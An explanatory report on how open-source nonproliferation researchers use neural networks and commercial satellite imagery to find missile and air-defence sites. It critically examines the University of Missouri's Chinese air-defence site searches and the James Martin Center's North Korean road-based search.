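# Open-source nonproliferation research using deep learning on satellite imagery

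## Searching satellite images outside government

Open-source nonproliferation research is the study of nuclear weapons, missiles and their supporting facilities using information that anyone may lawfully obtain. The researchers work at universities, institutes and charities. They read budget documents, watch military television and study commercial satellite images. Since the late 2010s, a few have trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from labelled examples) to look for missile bases, air-defence sites and nuclear facilities in more images than a person could search. How well these searches have worked is also relevant to the newer question of whether researchers outside government could help monitor an international agreement on AI. Data centres would be the most visible things to monitor under such an agreement.

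### Who does the work

The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, is best known for counting warheads. Its *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025) lists the Nuclear Information Project's sources as official documents, testimony, freedom-of-information releases and the project's own reading of commercial satellite images. It also proposes "cooperative technical means", remote monitoring in which the monitored state helps, for example by exposing agreed objects to satellites at agreed times. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes a rare test of the warhead counts. In 2010 Korda's colleagues Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 warheads for the United States when the Obama administration declassified the true number, 5,113. China publishes no figure, so nobody can check whether the method is as accurate there.

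The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies is part of Middlebury, an American college that is closing the graduate programmes of its institute in Monterey, California, by summer 2027 but keeping the center. The center's analysts focus more on finding missile and nuclear sites that nobody has publicly described, while Open Nuclear Network, a programme of the Austrian peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens, mostly watches sites whose locations are known. In *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, Shin, Richard and colleagues (2024) followed nuclear test sites in North Korea, Russia, the United States and China from July 2023 to March 2024. University groups supply much of the technical knowledge. Researchers at Princeton and at RWTH Aachen in Germany study verification methods, and a team at the University of Missouri built neural networks to search for Chinese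 air-defence sites.

None of these groups has much money. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, 2019) describes organisations with very small budgets whose image licences may forbid them to publish the picture that supports a finding. Most analysts outside government, including Korda, are self-taught.

States monitor one another's compliance with treaties using their own satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaties call national technical means. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) lists photoreconnaissance satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance, and notes that the United States and Russia would run these with or without a treaty because they want the intelligence. A treaty can protect this monitoring. In the 2010 New START treaty, which expired in February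 2026, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use concealment that impeded verification. The promise about concealment did not apply to concealment practices at bases for intercontinental missiles or to shelters against the weather. No government has made such promises to a university, so one that hides a launcher from a commercial satellite breaks no obligation to the researcher who bought the image.

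Governments can also draw on secret sources and negotiated inspections, and they alone decide whether another state has broken an agreement, which the Congressional Research Service calls "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Outside researchers are freer to show their work, because they can share an analysis that contains nothing classified with allies, adversaries and newspapers. For this reason, Ulrich and colleagues think governments could gain from working with outside researchers.

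US intelligence and defence organisations have been trying to automate the search of imagery for more than six decades. They still rely mainly on people to do it, according to *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy institute.

### Sharpness, coverage and return visits

Which sites a search can find depends first on the spatial resolution and revisit rate of the images. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, defines spatial resolution as the smallest adjacent features on the ground that a viewer can tell apart. In practice, people quote the width of ground that one pixel covers. Pixels are square, so one 30-metre pixel covers the same area as a hundred 3-metre pixels or ten thousand 30-centimetre pixels. Revisit rate is how often a satellite or fleet of satellites returns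 to photograph the same place.

| Images | Pixels on a building 60 by 30 metres | Coverage and revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat, 30 m | 2 | Frames 185 km across; each satellite returns every 16 days |
| Planet, 3 m | 200 | Large fleet of small satellites; near-daily |
| Sub-metre, about 0.3 m | 20,000 | Strips about 13 km wide, mostly where a customer has placed an order |

Landsat is the US government's civilian programme, and its images are free. Planet is a commercial company. Pabian notes that a 30-centimetre image is sharp enough to tell a saloon car from an estate car. Much coarser images can also be useful. Pabian cites a declassified 1975 report in which the CIA speculated that foreign governments could map the larger Soviet air-defence sites from the first Landsat's images, whose pixels each covered 80 metres.

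With a single satellite camera, a sharper image covers a smaller area. Someone has to choose where to point the camera, so sharp images accumulate over places that were already well known, while a secret site is likely to be elsewhere. In Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*, James Martin Center analysts call searching for unknown facilities with high-resolution images "cost-prohibitive and inefficient" and say they increasingly use Planet and Landsat instead.

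Adding satellites eases the trade-off because a fleet can return often even if each satellite covers little ground. Göttsche and Glaser (2021) even argue in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* that further gains in sharpness are no longer critical, and that the important change is now in how often satellites revisit a site. But frequent imaging of the whole world produces more pictures than people can examine, so researchers use software to search them.

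### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

People speak of "AI finding missile sites" when they may mean any of several jobs, which differ a good deal in difficulty.

Broad area search means looking through images of a large territory for objects whose locations are unknown. The software has to reject almost everything it processes.

Counting objects at a known site is a narrower task than searching for new sites. The analyst already knows where the airfield or missile base is and wants to count the aircraft or launchers there, perhaps every day. The background hardly varies, and an analyst can catch a wrong count comparatively easily by looking at the image.

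Detecting change means comparing images of one place from different dates. The James Martin Center's experience near Dawadmi in Saudi Arabia shows why this takes more than subtracting one image from another. An analyst writing in Jane's, a defence publisher, identified a missile base there in 2013. The center's staff knew of the base but gave it low priority, checking it every few years when a new sharp image appeared on Google Earth. In 2018 they noticed large new construction, had Planet take a high-resolution picture, and judged that the site was a Chinese-supplied plant for making ballistic missiles. In late 2019 US officials confirmed that the intelligence community had reached the same conclusion.

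The center's analysts later went back to two Landsat images, from April 2013 and November 2014. A commercial change-detection program run on the pair marked only differences in shadow. They then used another program to sort the pixels into 30 classes by their mix of wavelengths, a statistical method that involved no neural network. One class covered most of the buildings and some disturbed earth, and it spread markedly across the site between the two dates. The construction was therefore detectable in free images more than three years before anyone noticed it. The result is encouraging, but the analysts knew where to look and what had happened there, and their article recommends the commercial software they used. Nobody ran the same procedure on many other patches of desert to see how often it would flag housing estates and quarries as well.

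Radar can also detect changes, even at night and through cloud. Software overlays two radar images taken from the same flight path and calculates the differences. As Korda explains, this can reveal that vehicles or builders have disturbed a road that looks unchanged in an ordinary photograph.

The remaining task is judging what a site is for, which images often cannot settle. Shin and colleagues saw new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site but could not determine its exact purpose. They also report that at the American site in Nevada, it is nearly impossible to tell a conventional explosion in a tunnel from a very small nuclear experiment using satellite images alone. Analysts also get purposes wrong. Pabian lists a suspected uranium-enrichment plant in Syria that was a cotton mill, and a suspected reactor foundation in Iran that was a round hotel. The Federation of American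 Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* calls the work as much art as science, and cites distinguishing nuclear from non-nuclear storage as an example of the skill required. SCSP counts change detection and the persistent monitoring of objects as proven functions of computer vision, but not judging purpose.

### One image through a search

A researcher might search a province for air-defence sites, which are prepared positions for surface-to-air missiles. These sites usually have launch pads arranged around a radar or command post, and many have a distinctive layout when seen from above.

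The researcher first trains a convolutional network on image chips, which are small squares cut from satellite images and labelled "site" or "not a site". The network passes small numerical filters across each chip. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of tone. Later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, such as a ring of pads joined by tracks, and the last layer turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the filters, over many passes through the chips, until sites score high and other ground scores low. Real sites are few, so researchers commonly rotate and flip the chips to get more examples (an overhead image has no right way up), and start from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. They need to choose the "not a site" chips with equal care. If those chips all show farmland, the network may give a sewage works a high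 score because it was never trained to score circles of concrete low.

To search a new image 10 kilometres on a side, the software cuts it into chips 500 metres wide, starting a new chip every 250 metres so that a site on the edge of one chip falls well inside the next. This gives 1,521 chips, and the network scores each one.

The researcher then sets a confidence threshold, such as 0.9, and discards chips that score below it. The scores rank the chips, but a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that a site is there unless someone has calibrated the scores against actual results. Because the chips overlap, a single site often raises the scores of several neighbouring chips, so the software groups nearby detections into candidate sites, which a person has not yet accepted or rejected. If seven chips remain, with four overlapping around one spot, two around another and one alone, the software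 reports three candidate sites.

An analyst opens all three and finds that the cluster of four shows launch pads around a radar, the pair is a water-treatment plant, and the lone chip shows empty pads. The empty pads could be an abandoned site, a decoy or a position that a unit uses occasionally, and the analyst will need older images and perhaps other evidence to tell which. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* puts establishing context before collecting any imagery, but an analyst who starts from a machine's list has to establish it afterwards.

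Even the first candidate still needs confirmation. The network detected it by scoring it above a threshold, and the analyst identified what it was, but confirmation requires evidence that does not depend on that analyst's reading of the image. The site at Dawadmi was identified in 2018, but the public did not learn until late 2019 that US intelligence agreed.

### Scoring the search, and the trouble with rare objects

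Counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives describe how well a search did. Suppose a region has ten real sites and a search reports twelve locations, eight of them real. Those eight are true positives, the other four are false positives, and the two real sites the search missed are false negatives.

Precision is the share of reported sites that are real: 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of real sites that the search reported: 8 out of 10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

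F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which here comes to 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. A search that reported everything in sight, with recall of 1 and precision of 0.01, would have an ordinary average of about 0.5 and an F1 of 0.02. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and costs recall, and lowering it does the reverse.

All three numbers depend on a reference list, the set of sites that the scorer treats as real. For secret programmes, that list may be incomplete. If one of the four false positives was actually a site missing from the list, then the region had eleven sites, the search found nine, and its precision was 0.75. Researchers looking for unknown sites hope to find such cases, but they can distinguish them from real false positives only by examining each one.

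The rarity of sites causes a larger problem. A hypothetical territory of 50,000 square kilometres, this time cut into 500-metre chips without overlap, yields 200,000 chips. If 20 of them contain a site, a program that rejected every chip would be right 99.99% of the time but would find no sites, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure. A network that caught 18 of the 20 sites and wrongly flagged only 1% of the empty chips would raise about 2,000 false alarms, and its precision would be below 1%.

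On a laboratory test set of 1,000 site chips and 1,000 empty ones, the same network would find 900 sites and raise 10 false alarms, for a precision of 99%. Its precision is much lower in a search of real territory because a far larger share of the chips are empty. Precision on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to performance in a real search, and interpreting any precision figure requires knowing how many empty chips the test contained. Even if the network's error rate fell tenfold, to one empty chip in a thousand, the search would still produce about 200 false alarms along with 18 real sites.

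Whether that is acceptable depends on how the alarms are checked. An analyst who spent one minute on each of the 2,018 alarms would finish in about 34 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 200,000 chips. Almost all the alarms would be false, but the list would still cut review time by 99%. The calculation could be quite different if each alarm required buying a new sub-metre image. In either case, the analyst would not find the two missed sites, because nobody reviews the chips that fell below the threshold.

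## The University of Missouri's search for Chinese air-defence sites

Researchers at the University of Missouri's Center for Geospatial Intelligence ran the best-documented experiment of this kind, described in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017). They trained a convolutional network on air-defence sites elsewhere in China, ran it over about 90,000 square kilometres of the southeastern coast, and had people accept or reject the candidates. They had other people search the same coast without machine detections. Because they timed both groups and scored them against the same reference list, the experiment measures how much the network helped a human search, which a score on a laboratory test set cannot show.

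The coast faces Taiwan, and China had spent the previous 20 years building up its air defences. Most air-defence sites have four to six launch pads, often with a circular road joining them and banks of earth sheltering them. These features remain when the launchers, which are vehicles, drive away.

### Labels from a blog

The training labels began as a hobby project by Sean O'Connor, who spent ten years as an intelligence analyst in the US Air Force. He had searched Google Earth for air-defence sites around the world and published them on a blog as a file of map markers. Marcum and colleagues could not train a network directly on the file because it also included long-disused sites, early-warning radars, training grounds and garrisons.

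The Missouri team checked the site markers in two stages. First, a reviewer opened each marker over a high-resolution image from DigitalGlobe, a commercial satellite company, decided whether the image showed an air-defence site and, if it did, moved the marker to the site's centre. Then a more experienced analyst looked at each saved image chip and its label, and rejected a small percentage because the image had not downloaded properly or the identification looked doubtful. After both checks, 2,570 sites remained.

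A single image often cannot show whether a site is active, because units move launchers between sites, take them on exercises or park them in nearby buildings. The reviewers therefore accepted any place where they could see several launch areas in a recognisable pattern, whether or not the site seemed to be in use. A network trained on these labels can learn to recognise prepared positions but not to tell which of them hold missiles.

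The networks took inputs of at most 227 by 227 pixels, with each pixel covering one metre, so the team dropped 361 sites, 14% of the total, whose pads spread beyond a window of about 250 metres. This left 2,209 sites, including 357 in Egypt, 230 in Russia, 170 in Syria and 108 in China.

The team took its examples of ground without a site from four chips around each site, centred 5 kilometres to its north, south, east and west. Land that close tends to resemble the site's surroundings. But the team did not seek out objects that could be confused with a site, so a quarry or a water-treatment plant would enter the sample only by chance.

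Adding examples of empty ground can make a network more likely to report a mine, although one would normally expect the opposite. *LAMES* (2026), a dataset for detecting mines in satellite images, added 10,000 random patches of Chile as examples of ground without a mine. The share of mines that the network missed fell from 36% to 25%, while the false positive rate rose from 6.1% to 9.4%.

### Training on 94 sites

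Marcum and colleagues first trained networks on all 2,209 sites. Fourteen of these sites were on the coast they planned to search, and training on them would have given the networks an unfair advantage. For the search, they therefore trained new networks on Chinese sites alone and left out the 14, which reduced the number of training sites to 94.

That is very few for a convolutional network, so the team used augmentation, which means adding altered copies of each training chip. They made a black-and-white version of every colour chip, because about 3% of the coast's imagery was black and white. They shifted each version by 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres in eight directions, because a chip that software cuts from a new image will rarely have a site exactly in the middle. They then mirrored every chip and rotated it in steps of five degrees. Counting the originals, this multiplied the set by

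2 × 33 × 2 × 72 = 9,504,

which turned 94 site chips into 893,376. With the empty ground treated in the same way, the full training set came to about 4.5 million chips. The copies teach the network to ignore a site's position and orientation. They cannot show it a layout that none of the 94 sites has.

The team also used transfer learning, starting from networks already trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures. Training on the satellite chips then only had to adjust the networks' existing filters.

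The team divided the chips into five parts, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. They measured accuracy by averaging the share of sites the network accepted and the share of empty chips it rejected, so a network that rejected everything would score 50%. The best of four designs was ResNet-101, which has about 100 layers of filters. It scored 98.2%, accepting 96.7% of the sites and rejecting 99.7% of the empty chips.

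The best network trained on the worldwide set had scored 96.8% according to the paper's summary, but its tables list 96.6% or 96.4%, depending on whether the training included black-and-white copies. Marcum and colleagues consider this strong evidence that training on one country worked better, even though the Chinese set had less than a twentieth as many sites. They attribute the better result to Chinese sites looking more alike than sites across the world.

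The comparison is weaker than it appears because the two networks were tested on different sites. If Chinese sites are more alike, they may be easier for any network to recognise, including one trained on sites worldwide. Testing both networks on the same Chinese sites would have been fairer. The Chinese score also had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points across the five rounds, since each round tested only about 19 sites and a single miss lowered the acceptance rate by about five points. The high score does show that 94 sites were enough to train a network that recognised most other Chinese sites.

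### Sixty hours or 42 minutes

The team divided the coast into ten cells, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, covering about 94,000 square kilometres of land in total. O'Connor's compilation listed 14 sites in this area. The team deliberately included three cells with no listed sites.

Three undergraduates searched by eye. They had each spent 500 to 900 hours extracting map features from high-resolution images, and their supervisor rated them well above average, but they knew nothing about air-defence sites. They received a one-hour briefing, about 15 example pictures from other parts of China and a page of advice. Each then searched the coast alone, marking sites and recording their time.

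For the assisted search, the software cut the images into chips 256 metres wide, with neighbouring chips overlapping by 75%. The network scored 19.7 million chips. The software discarded those with a confidence score below 0.99, grouped the rest into about 2,100 candidate sites and ranked them. The reviewer then viewed the candidates one by one on a web page, each with a wider view of its surroundings, and pressed a key to accept or reject each one.

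Six people reviewed the candidates after the same briefing. Four were novices who had never analysed satellite images. The other two were Davis, the paper's second author, and a student who had analysed imagery in the military, and both had at least 1,000 hours of experience.

| Searcher | Method | Time | Real sites found, of 16 | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | By eye | 76.8 hours | 15 | 0 | 96.8% |
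| Student 2 | By eye | 61.5 hours | 12 | 2 | 80.0% |
| Student 3 | By eye | 41.5 hours | 14 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Novice 1 | Candidates | 34.9 minutes | 15 | 1 | 93.8% |
| Novice 2 | Candidates | 49.5 minutes | 15 | 1 | 93.8% |
| Novice 3 | Candidates | 45.0 minutes | 11 | 1 | 78.6% |
| Novice 4 | Candidates | 39.9 minutes | 14 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Davis | Candidates | 26.5 minutes | 15 | 0 | 96.8% |
| Former military analyst | Candidates | 59.4 minutes | 15 | 0 | 96.8% |

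The students searching by eye took 59.9 hours on average and had an average F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 90.0%. The assisted novices averaged 42.3 minutes and 89.9%. The F1 averages are so close partly by luck, since scores within each group ranged over more than 15 points, and with 16 sites and seven people, one careless reviewer could have moved an average by several points. The difference in time is much more convincing, because the slowest assisted novice finished in under an hour and the fastest student needed 41.5 hours.

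The comparison also favoured the students, who had far more practice with images than the novices. The experiment included no novices searching by eye and no practised students reviewing candidates, so it cannot separate the effects of the software and experience. Davis's perfect precision is weaker evidence than the other results because Davis had studied O'Connor's compilation and written the briefing.

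### What the 81-fold speed-up leaves out

Marcum and colleagues report that the assisted search was 81 times faster. To calculate this, they first subtracted 2.7 hours from the students' average, because the students had covered some land that the network did not process. They then divided the remaining 57.2 hours by 42.3 minutes. The figure therefore compares only the time spent looking at images.

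The computer processing took longer than the human review of the images. Preparing the training set and training the network took about 23 hours, and scoring the chips took about 13 hours on four graphics processors. Before that, a server cut up the images and loaded them into a database, which took about eight hours for a full cell. If one server did this for the ten cells in turn, the whole job would have taken roughly 100 hours, longer than any student's search. Most of those hours needed no human attention, so the method did save labour. But someone who needed an answer about one new region within a day might not get it any sooner this way.

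The paper doesn't report how long people spent checking labels. If checking took, say, five minutes per site for both stages together, 2,570 sites would take about 214 hours, nearly four times what the assisted search saved on this coast. The 108 Chinese sites alone would take nine hours, and the first search saved several times that. Either way, the labels need checking only once, so the checking time per search falls each time the same network is reused. The calculation also excludes O'Connor's own work and the images, to which DigitalGlobe's charitable foundation gave the team access. The team wrote that the study would not have been possible without them.

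### Where the precision came from

At the 0.99 threshold the team used for the search, the network had a false positive rate of 1.6% on the test set. If that rate had held on the coast, 19.7 million chips would have produced about 315,000 false alarms. But the search produced 9,278 detections, true and false combined, or fewer than one per 2,000 chips.

The test set was too small to predict this. It had only 376 different empty chips, so an error rate of 1.6% means six errors. A sample of that size can show that errors are uncommon, but not whether the rate is one in 500 or one in 5,000. The 1.6% is also odd, because the same network wrongly accepted only 0.3% of empty chips at the much looser threshold of 0.5, and a stricter threshold should not produce more false alarms. The team may have counted an empty chip as an error whenever the network rejected it with less than 99% confidence. Even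 a rate of 0.3% would have meant about 59,000 false alarms on the coast.

Grouping reduced the 9,278 detections to 2,079 candidates. Most points on the ground lay in about 16 overlapping chips, and the software gave each detection extra weight for every other detection nearby, using the factor

e^(−d/D),

where d is the distance between the two and D sets how fast the influence fades. It ignored anything more than 150 metres away. If D was also 150 metres, a neighbour 64 metres away counted for about two-thirds of its score. The software then moved every point repeatedly towards the local centre of weight until the points stopped moving, and treated those that ended up together as one candidate. Candidates with the most total weight went to the top of the list.

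Of the 2,079 candidates, 15 were real sites, so the software alone had a precision of 0.7% and an F1 score of 1.4%. Review by the four novices raised precision to about 95%. In their more than 8,200 judgments of false candidates, they wrongly accepted three, and in their 60 judgments of real sites, they correctly accepted 55. They could do this at an average of about 1.2 seconds per candidate only because most false candidates look nothing like a missile site to a person.

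The software reduced the area that people had to examine. If each candidate is counted as one chip, the reviewers examined about 136 square kilometres, or 0.15% of the land processed. This is valuable, but news coverage described a different result. SpaceNews, a trade publication, reported that the computer took an average of 42 minutes to search and matched the 90% accuracy of human analysts. Both figures describe the novices' performance. beSpacific's *AI Can Help Hunt Down Missile Sites in China*, which reproduces part of a magazine report, also credits the 90% to the network and calls the people the network matched "expert human imagery analysts", although they were undergraduates new to the subject. In the same passage, Davis correctly explains that humans reviewed the locations the algorithms found.

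### The site that nobody saw

All six reviewers missed the same site, in one of the northern cells, because the software had removed it from the list they were shown. The network had given one chip there a score of 99.999%, among the highest possible, but no neighbouring chip passed the threshold, and the software discarded isolated detections. The best score a reviewer could achieve was therefore 15 out of 16.

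The team had good reason for the rule, since a lone detection is more likely to be a mistake than a cluster is. They note that they could have adjusted it but did not. A strict rule for removing false alarms can thus discard a real site that the network detected, and the people who receive the final results won't know it was dropped. The team discovered this error only because the site was already on the reference list.

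Reviewers missed other sites because they hurried or misjudged the images. The third novice rejected four real sites that the software had presented, including one of only two coastal sites that were not in O'Connor's compilation.

All three students had already found these two sites by eye before anyone reviewed the machine's candidates, so AI did not discover them. The assisted search found no others. The network did detect both sites without having seen them in training, and one had its pads in a semicircle facing Taiwan, a layout the team had not found at any other Chinese site in its collection. This is a small sign that the network could recognise variations on what it had learned.

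### How sure is the figure of sixteen?

Every recall figure in the study assumes that the coast had exactly 16 sites of this kind, 14 from the compilation and two that the students found. Marcum and colleagues say they are "extremely confident" in the number, because nine people searched in two different ways and none of them found a seventeenth.

That agreement is good evidence that they did not miss a site with an obvious ring of pads. It is weaker evidence for unusual or camouflaged sites, because Davis had prepared the briefing and example pictures that the other eight people used. The six who reviewed candidates also saw only what the network had detected. If a site resembled none of the examples, both the people and the software might have missed it.

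The recall figures also apply only to compact sites, because the team had removed any site too wide for the network's input from the collection that supplied the 14 known sites. The students could have reported larger sites but did not, so there may have been none on this coast. In a region with many large sites, the network would probably do worse. The team also excluded about 5,100 square kilometres of mostly rural land where the available images had pixels of two metres or more. None of the 16 sites was there, although the students had only low-resolution images of that land to search.

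People identified the 16 sites from images. Nobody visited them to check, and the study offers no independent confirmation. Archaeologists can usually check such identifications on the ground. *The Barrier of meaning in archaeological data science* (2021) describes a survey of about 2,000 square kilometres in Iraq, where experienced archaeologists picked out 166 ancient sites in images and then visited them. Twenty-one, or 13%, turned out not to be sites, which the archaeologists could not have learned from the images. The error rate for missile sites is probably lower, because a ring of concrete pads is much more distinctive than the worn remains of a settlement.

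The paper gives coordinates for all 16 sites, so other researchers can check the identifications against newer images. SpaceNews reported that readers could also try the search on a demonstration website. Davis also told SpaceNews that mobile ballistic missile launchers, such as North Korea's, are harder to find because they can hide in a cave and come out only to fire.

### Adding launch pads and launchers

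A precision of 0.7% is tolerable when the region is small and a reviewer needs only about a second per candidate. But the coast is less than 1% of China. If the rest of the country produced candidates at the same rate, a national search would yield about 225,000, which one novice could review in about 76 hours. That is still far faster than searching by eye, which would take more than 6,000 hours, but few people could stay alert through 225,000 images that are almost all false positives.

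In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) call this problem "error fatigue" and worry that it will turn analysts against such software. They estimate that a 99% accurate detector would make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres of half-metre imagery. Their solution relies on an air-defence site having recognisable parts. A water-treatment plant may also have circles joined by tracks, but it should not have missile launchers on them.

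They first replaced the site detector with one based on NASNet, a network design another team had found by automated search, and trained it on 101 Chinese sites outside the coastal test area. It scored 99.4% in cross-validation. The paper compares this with 96.4% for the 2017 network, but that figure comes from the older test on worldwide sites. When trained on Chinese sites, the 2017 network had scored 98.2%, so the improvement on similar data was much smaller.

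On the coast, the new detector produced 354 candidates, including all 16 sites, compared with about 2,100 candidates from the old one. Cannaday and colleagues also report that the number of detections before grouping fell 44-fold, from 93,000 to 2,079, but both figures are doubtful. Marcum and colleagues had counted 9,278 detections. The new study's looser threshold of 0.9 might explain the tenfold difference, but so might a misplaced digit. The 2017 study had exactly 2,079 candidates, which suggests that the second figure is a copying error. Cannaday and colleagues also state that both networks located all 16 sites. The 2017 network's raw detections did include all 16, but only 15 reached its reviewers.

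In the second stage, which was new, the software used a sharper image of each candidate, with half-metre pixels, covering a square 640 metres wide. Separate networks then searched this image for launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles. These objects are far more numerous than the sites they belong to, so training examples were easier to find. The team had 3,910 empty pads and 2,733 launch vehicles from Chinese sites outside the coastal area.

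The software reduced the results to a few numbers for each candidate, such as how many separate launch vehicles it had detected within 150 metres of the centre. The team tried several ways of using these numbers to decide which candidates to keep. In the simplest, the software kept a candidate if any type of object reached its own threshold, such as three launch vehicles. A small neural network that combined the numbers for all the object types gave the best results.

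| Method | Real sites kept, of 16 | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site detector alone | 16 | 338 | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| With parts, keeping every site | 16 | 39 | 29.1% | 45.1% |
| With parts, highest F1 | 15 | 11 | 57.7% | 71.4% |

When every site was kept, errors fell from 338 to 39, a reduction of 88.5%. The paper's headline claim, a reduction of more than 85% at 100% recall, covers this combination and four similar ones. Allowing one site to be missed cut the errors to 12, including the missed site. In a search for secret sites, keeping every site is usually better because a reviewer can dismiss 39 false candidates in a minute or so.

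The parts also improved the order of the list. With the site detector alone, the 16 real sites had an average rank of 62.8 among the 354 candidates. Adding the scores for all the parts, with weights that the researchers chose, brought this to 15.9. A perfect list would have the sites in the first 16 places, for an average of 8.5. Launch vehicles helped more than any other single part. Sites with launchers present therefore probably rise furthest, while the rank of a site whose launchers are away depends on its empty pads. That suits an analyst for some purposes, but a new site that has yet to receive its launchers could end up lower on the list.

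These results need more caution than those of 2017. The team used the same coast and the same 16 sites, so they did not test how the method would do in a new region. They trained the detectors and set the thresholds on sites elsewhere, which was sound practice. But they tried more than 200 combinations of parts, measures and decision methods on the coast and reported the ones that scored best there. With only 16 real sites, some combinations will do well by luck, so the best score is likely to overstate how well that combination works. A fair test would fix one combination in advance and run it on another coast. The study also had no human reviewers, so it did not measure whether a shorter list makes people faster or more accurate.

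### Searches in other places

The Missouri group seems to have moved on to other objects without running that test. *Information fusion for robust detection of scarce features/objects*, a doctoral thesis on the later work, describes the air-defence search in southeastern China and then applies similar methods to construction sites and engineering vehicles.

Other teams have searched areas as large for things that are easier to find. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a system that searched 119,000 square kilometres of Pennsylvania in two hours and detected 3,200 fracking wells. That is one well for every 37 square kilometres, whereas the Chinese coast had one air-defence site for every 5,500. If all 3,200 detections were real wells, and the search had also produced false alarms at the 2017 Missouri study's rate of about one per 43 square kilometres, more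 than half of its reports would still have been correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred on the Chinese coast.

A search in Brazil did find places missing from an official register. *Mining and Tailings Dam Detection In Satellite Imagery Using Deep Learning* (2020) covers two areas, in the states of Minas Gerais and Pará, totalling about 237,000 square kilometres. It reports about 200 large unregistered gold-mining areas, many in or near protected indigenous land, along with a considerable number of false positives. Mines of this kind are much larger than air-defence sites. Two mines that the network correctly detected covered 12 and 0.7 square kilometres, while an air-defence site small enough for the Missouri network covers less than 0.05. People living around an unregistered mine may also have known about it for years, so it is not necessarily hidden.

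## Middlebury's machine-learning searches

The Missouri team had 94 Chinese air-defence sites to train a network on, and those sites looked much alike. Analysts at the James Martin Center, who were looking for North Korea's hidden missile sites, knew of fewer than 20. They had noticed that these sites often lie at the ends of new mountain roads, so they worked with two companies to search the whole country for such roads. Planet supplied a monthly record of new roads at a resolution of 5 metres. OmniSci, which made database software that ran on graphics processors, supplied a way to combine the road record with maps of the terrain.

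The main public account of the project comes from two short, undated talk announcements. In one, on a webinar website, OmniSci wrote that "we" chose the method and found the results. In the other, for its own online summit, OmniSci used almost the same words but credited the center with both. In both versions, the idea about mountain roads came from the center, but it is unclear who did the modelling.

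### From new roads to a list of places

The neural network in this project detected roads, not missile sites, and Planet sold its results to customers of all kinds. Planet's *Technical Specification* describes the current version, which may differ from the one the center used. The current version is a U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel rather than scoring a whole image chip. Planet trained it on about 10,000 of its own images, paired with Microsoft's open maps of roads and buildings. On images held back from training, the network's precision for roads was 0.77 and its recall was 0.68, so it missed nearly a third of the road pixels.

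Combining all the images from a week or month removes much of the noise that the atmosphere causes in any one of them. Software then uses each pixel's past scores to predict its next one and calculates

z = (observed score − predicted score) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is a measure of how far the score usually strays. Planet reports a change only where z exceeds 10.5. If the scores strayed in the pattern of a bell curve, even a z of 6 would turn up by chance only about once in a billion measurements. Planet nevertheless found that most detections below 10.5 were false, so the scores must be far more erratic than that.

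Planet's staff checked hundreds of reported changes in more than 100 regions and found that 94% were real. They could not properly measure recall, the share of real changes that the software detects, because any large list of road changes they could compile would come from the same software. Recall matters more in a search for hidden missile sites. A mountain track 4 metres wide does not fill a 5-metre pixel, and trees may cover part of it. If the center's search required a new road, analysts would not have been shown any site whose road the software missed.

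The search combined the road changes with elevation, slope and topographic position, which is a spot's height relative to the ground around it. A valley floor at 400 metres, surrounded by land averaging 550 metres, has a topographic position of minus 150 metres. A hilltop at the same elevation would have a positive value.

Analysts worked out these values for the known sites, partly by hand, and then searched the country for places with similar ones. The announcements don't give the values, but in a hypothetical case every known site might lie between 200 and 700 metres above sea level, on ground with a slope below 15%, at least 80 metres lower than its surroundings and within 300 metres of a new road. The software would keep only places that met all four conditions. If it missed a known site, an analyst could loosen one condition and search again. OmniSci called this a "human in the loop"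 process. Here the phrase means that people set the terms of the search beforehand, although it usually suggests that they check what a machine has found.

### Why so few examples favoured rules

A network trained on the sites themselves would have had very few examples to learn from, and adding altered copies, as the Missouri team did, would not have supplied new layouts. Testing would also have been difficult. If the center had 18 sites and, like the Missouri team, held back a fifth of them at a time, each test would have covered three or four sites, and one miss would have lowered recall by at least 25 percentage points.

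Unlike Chinese air-defence sites, North Korean missile bases also have no common appearance that a network could easily learn. Beyond Parallel, a North Korea project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes most of the missile operating bases as rudimentary, with few large buildings or paved roads. They often spread along narrow dead-end valleys. Most image chips of such a base might show only trees and a track. But the bases do share a type of location, which is fairly easy to write down as a rule.

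Rules also let analysts use knowledge that is not in the pictures, such as why an army that expects air attack would choose a steep valley. When the software lists a place, the analyst can see which conditions it met, while a network's score comes with no such explanation.

Other researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of examples by generating artificial images. *Deepfake Geospatial Information* (Glaser 2023) describes work at Princeton and in Berlin that adapted an image generator using 202 satellite pictures of nuclear power plants, partly to learn whether artificial images could improve detection software. That was still more than ten times the number of missile sites the center knew of. Power plants also look more alike than missile sites, which appear as valleys with a few sheds.

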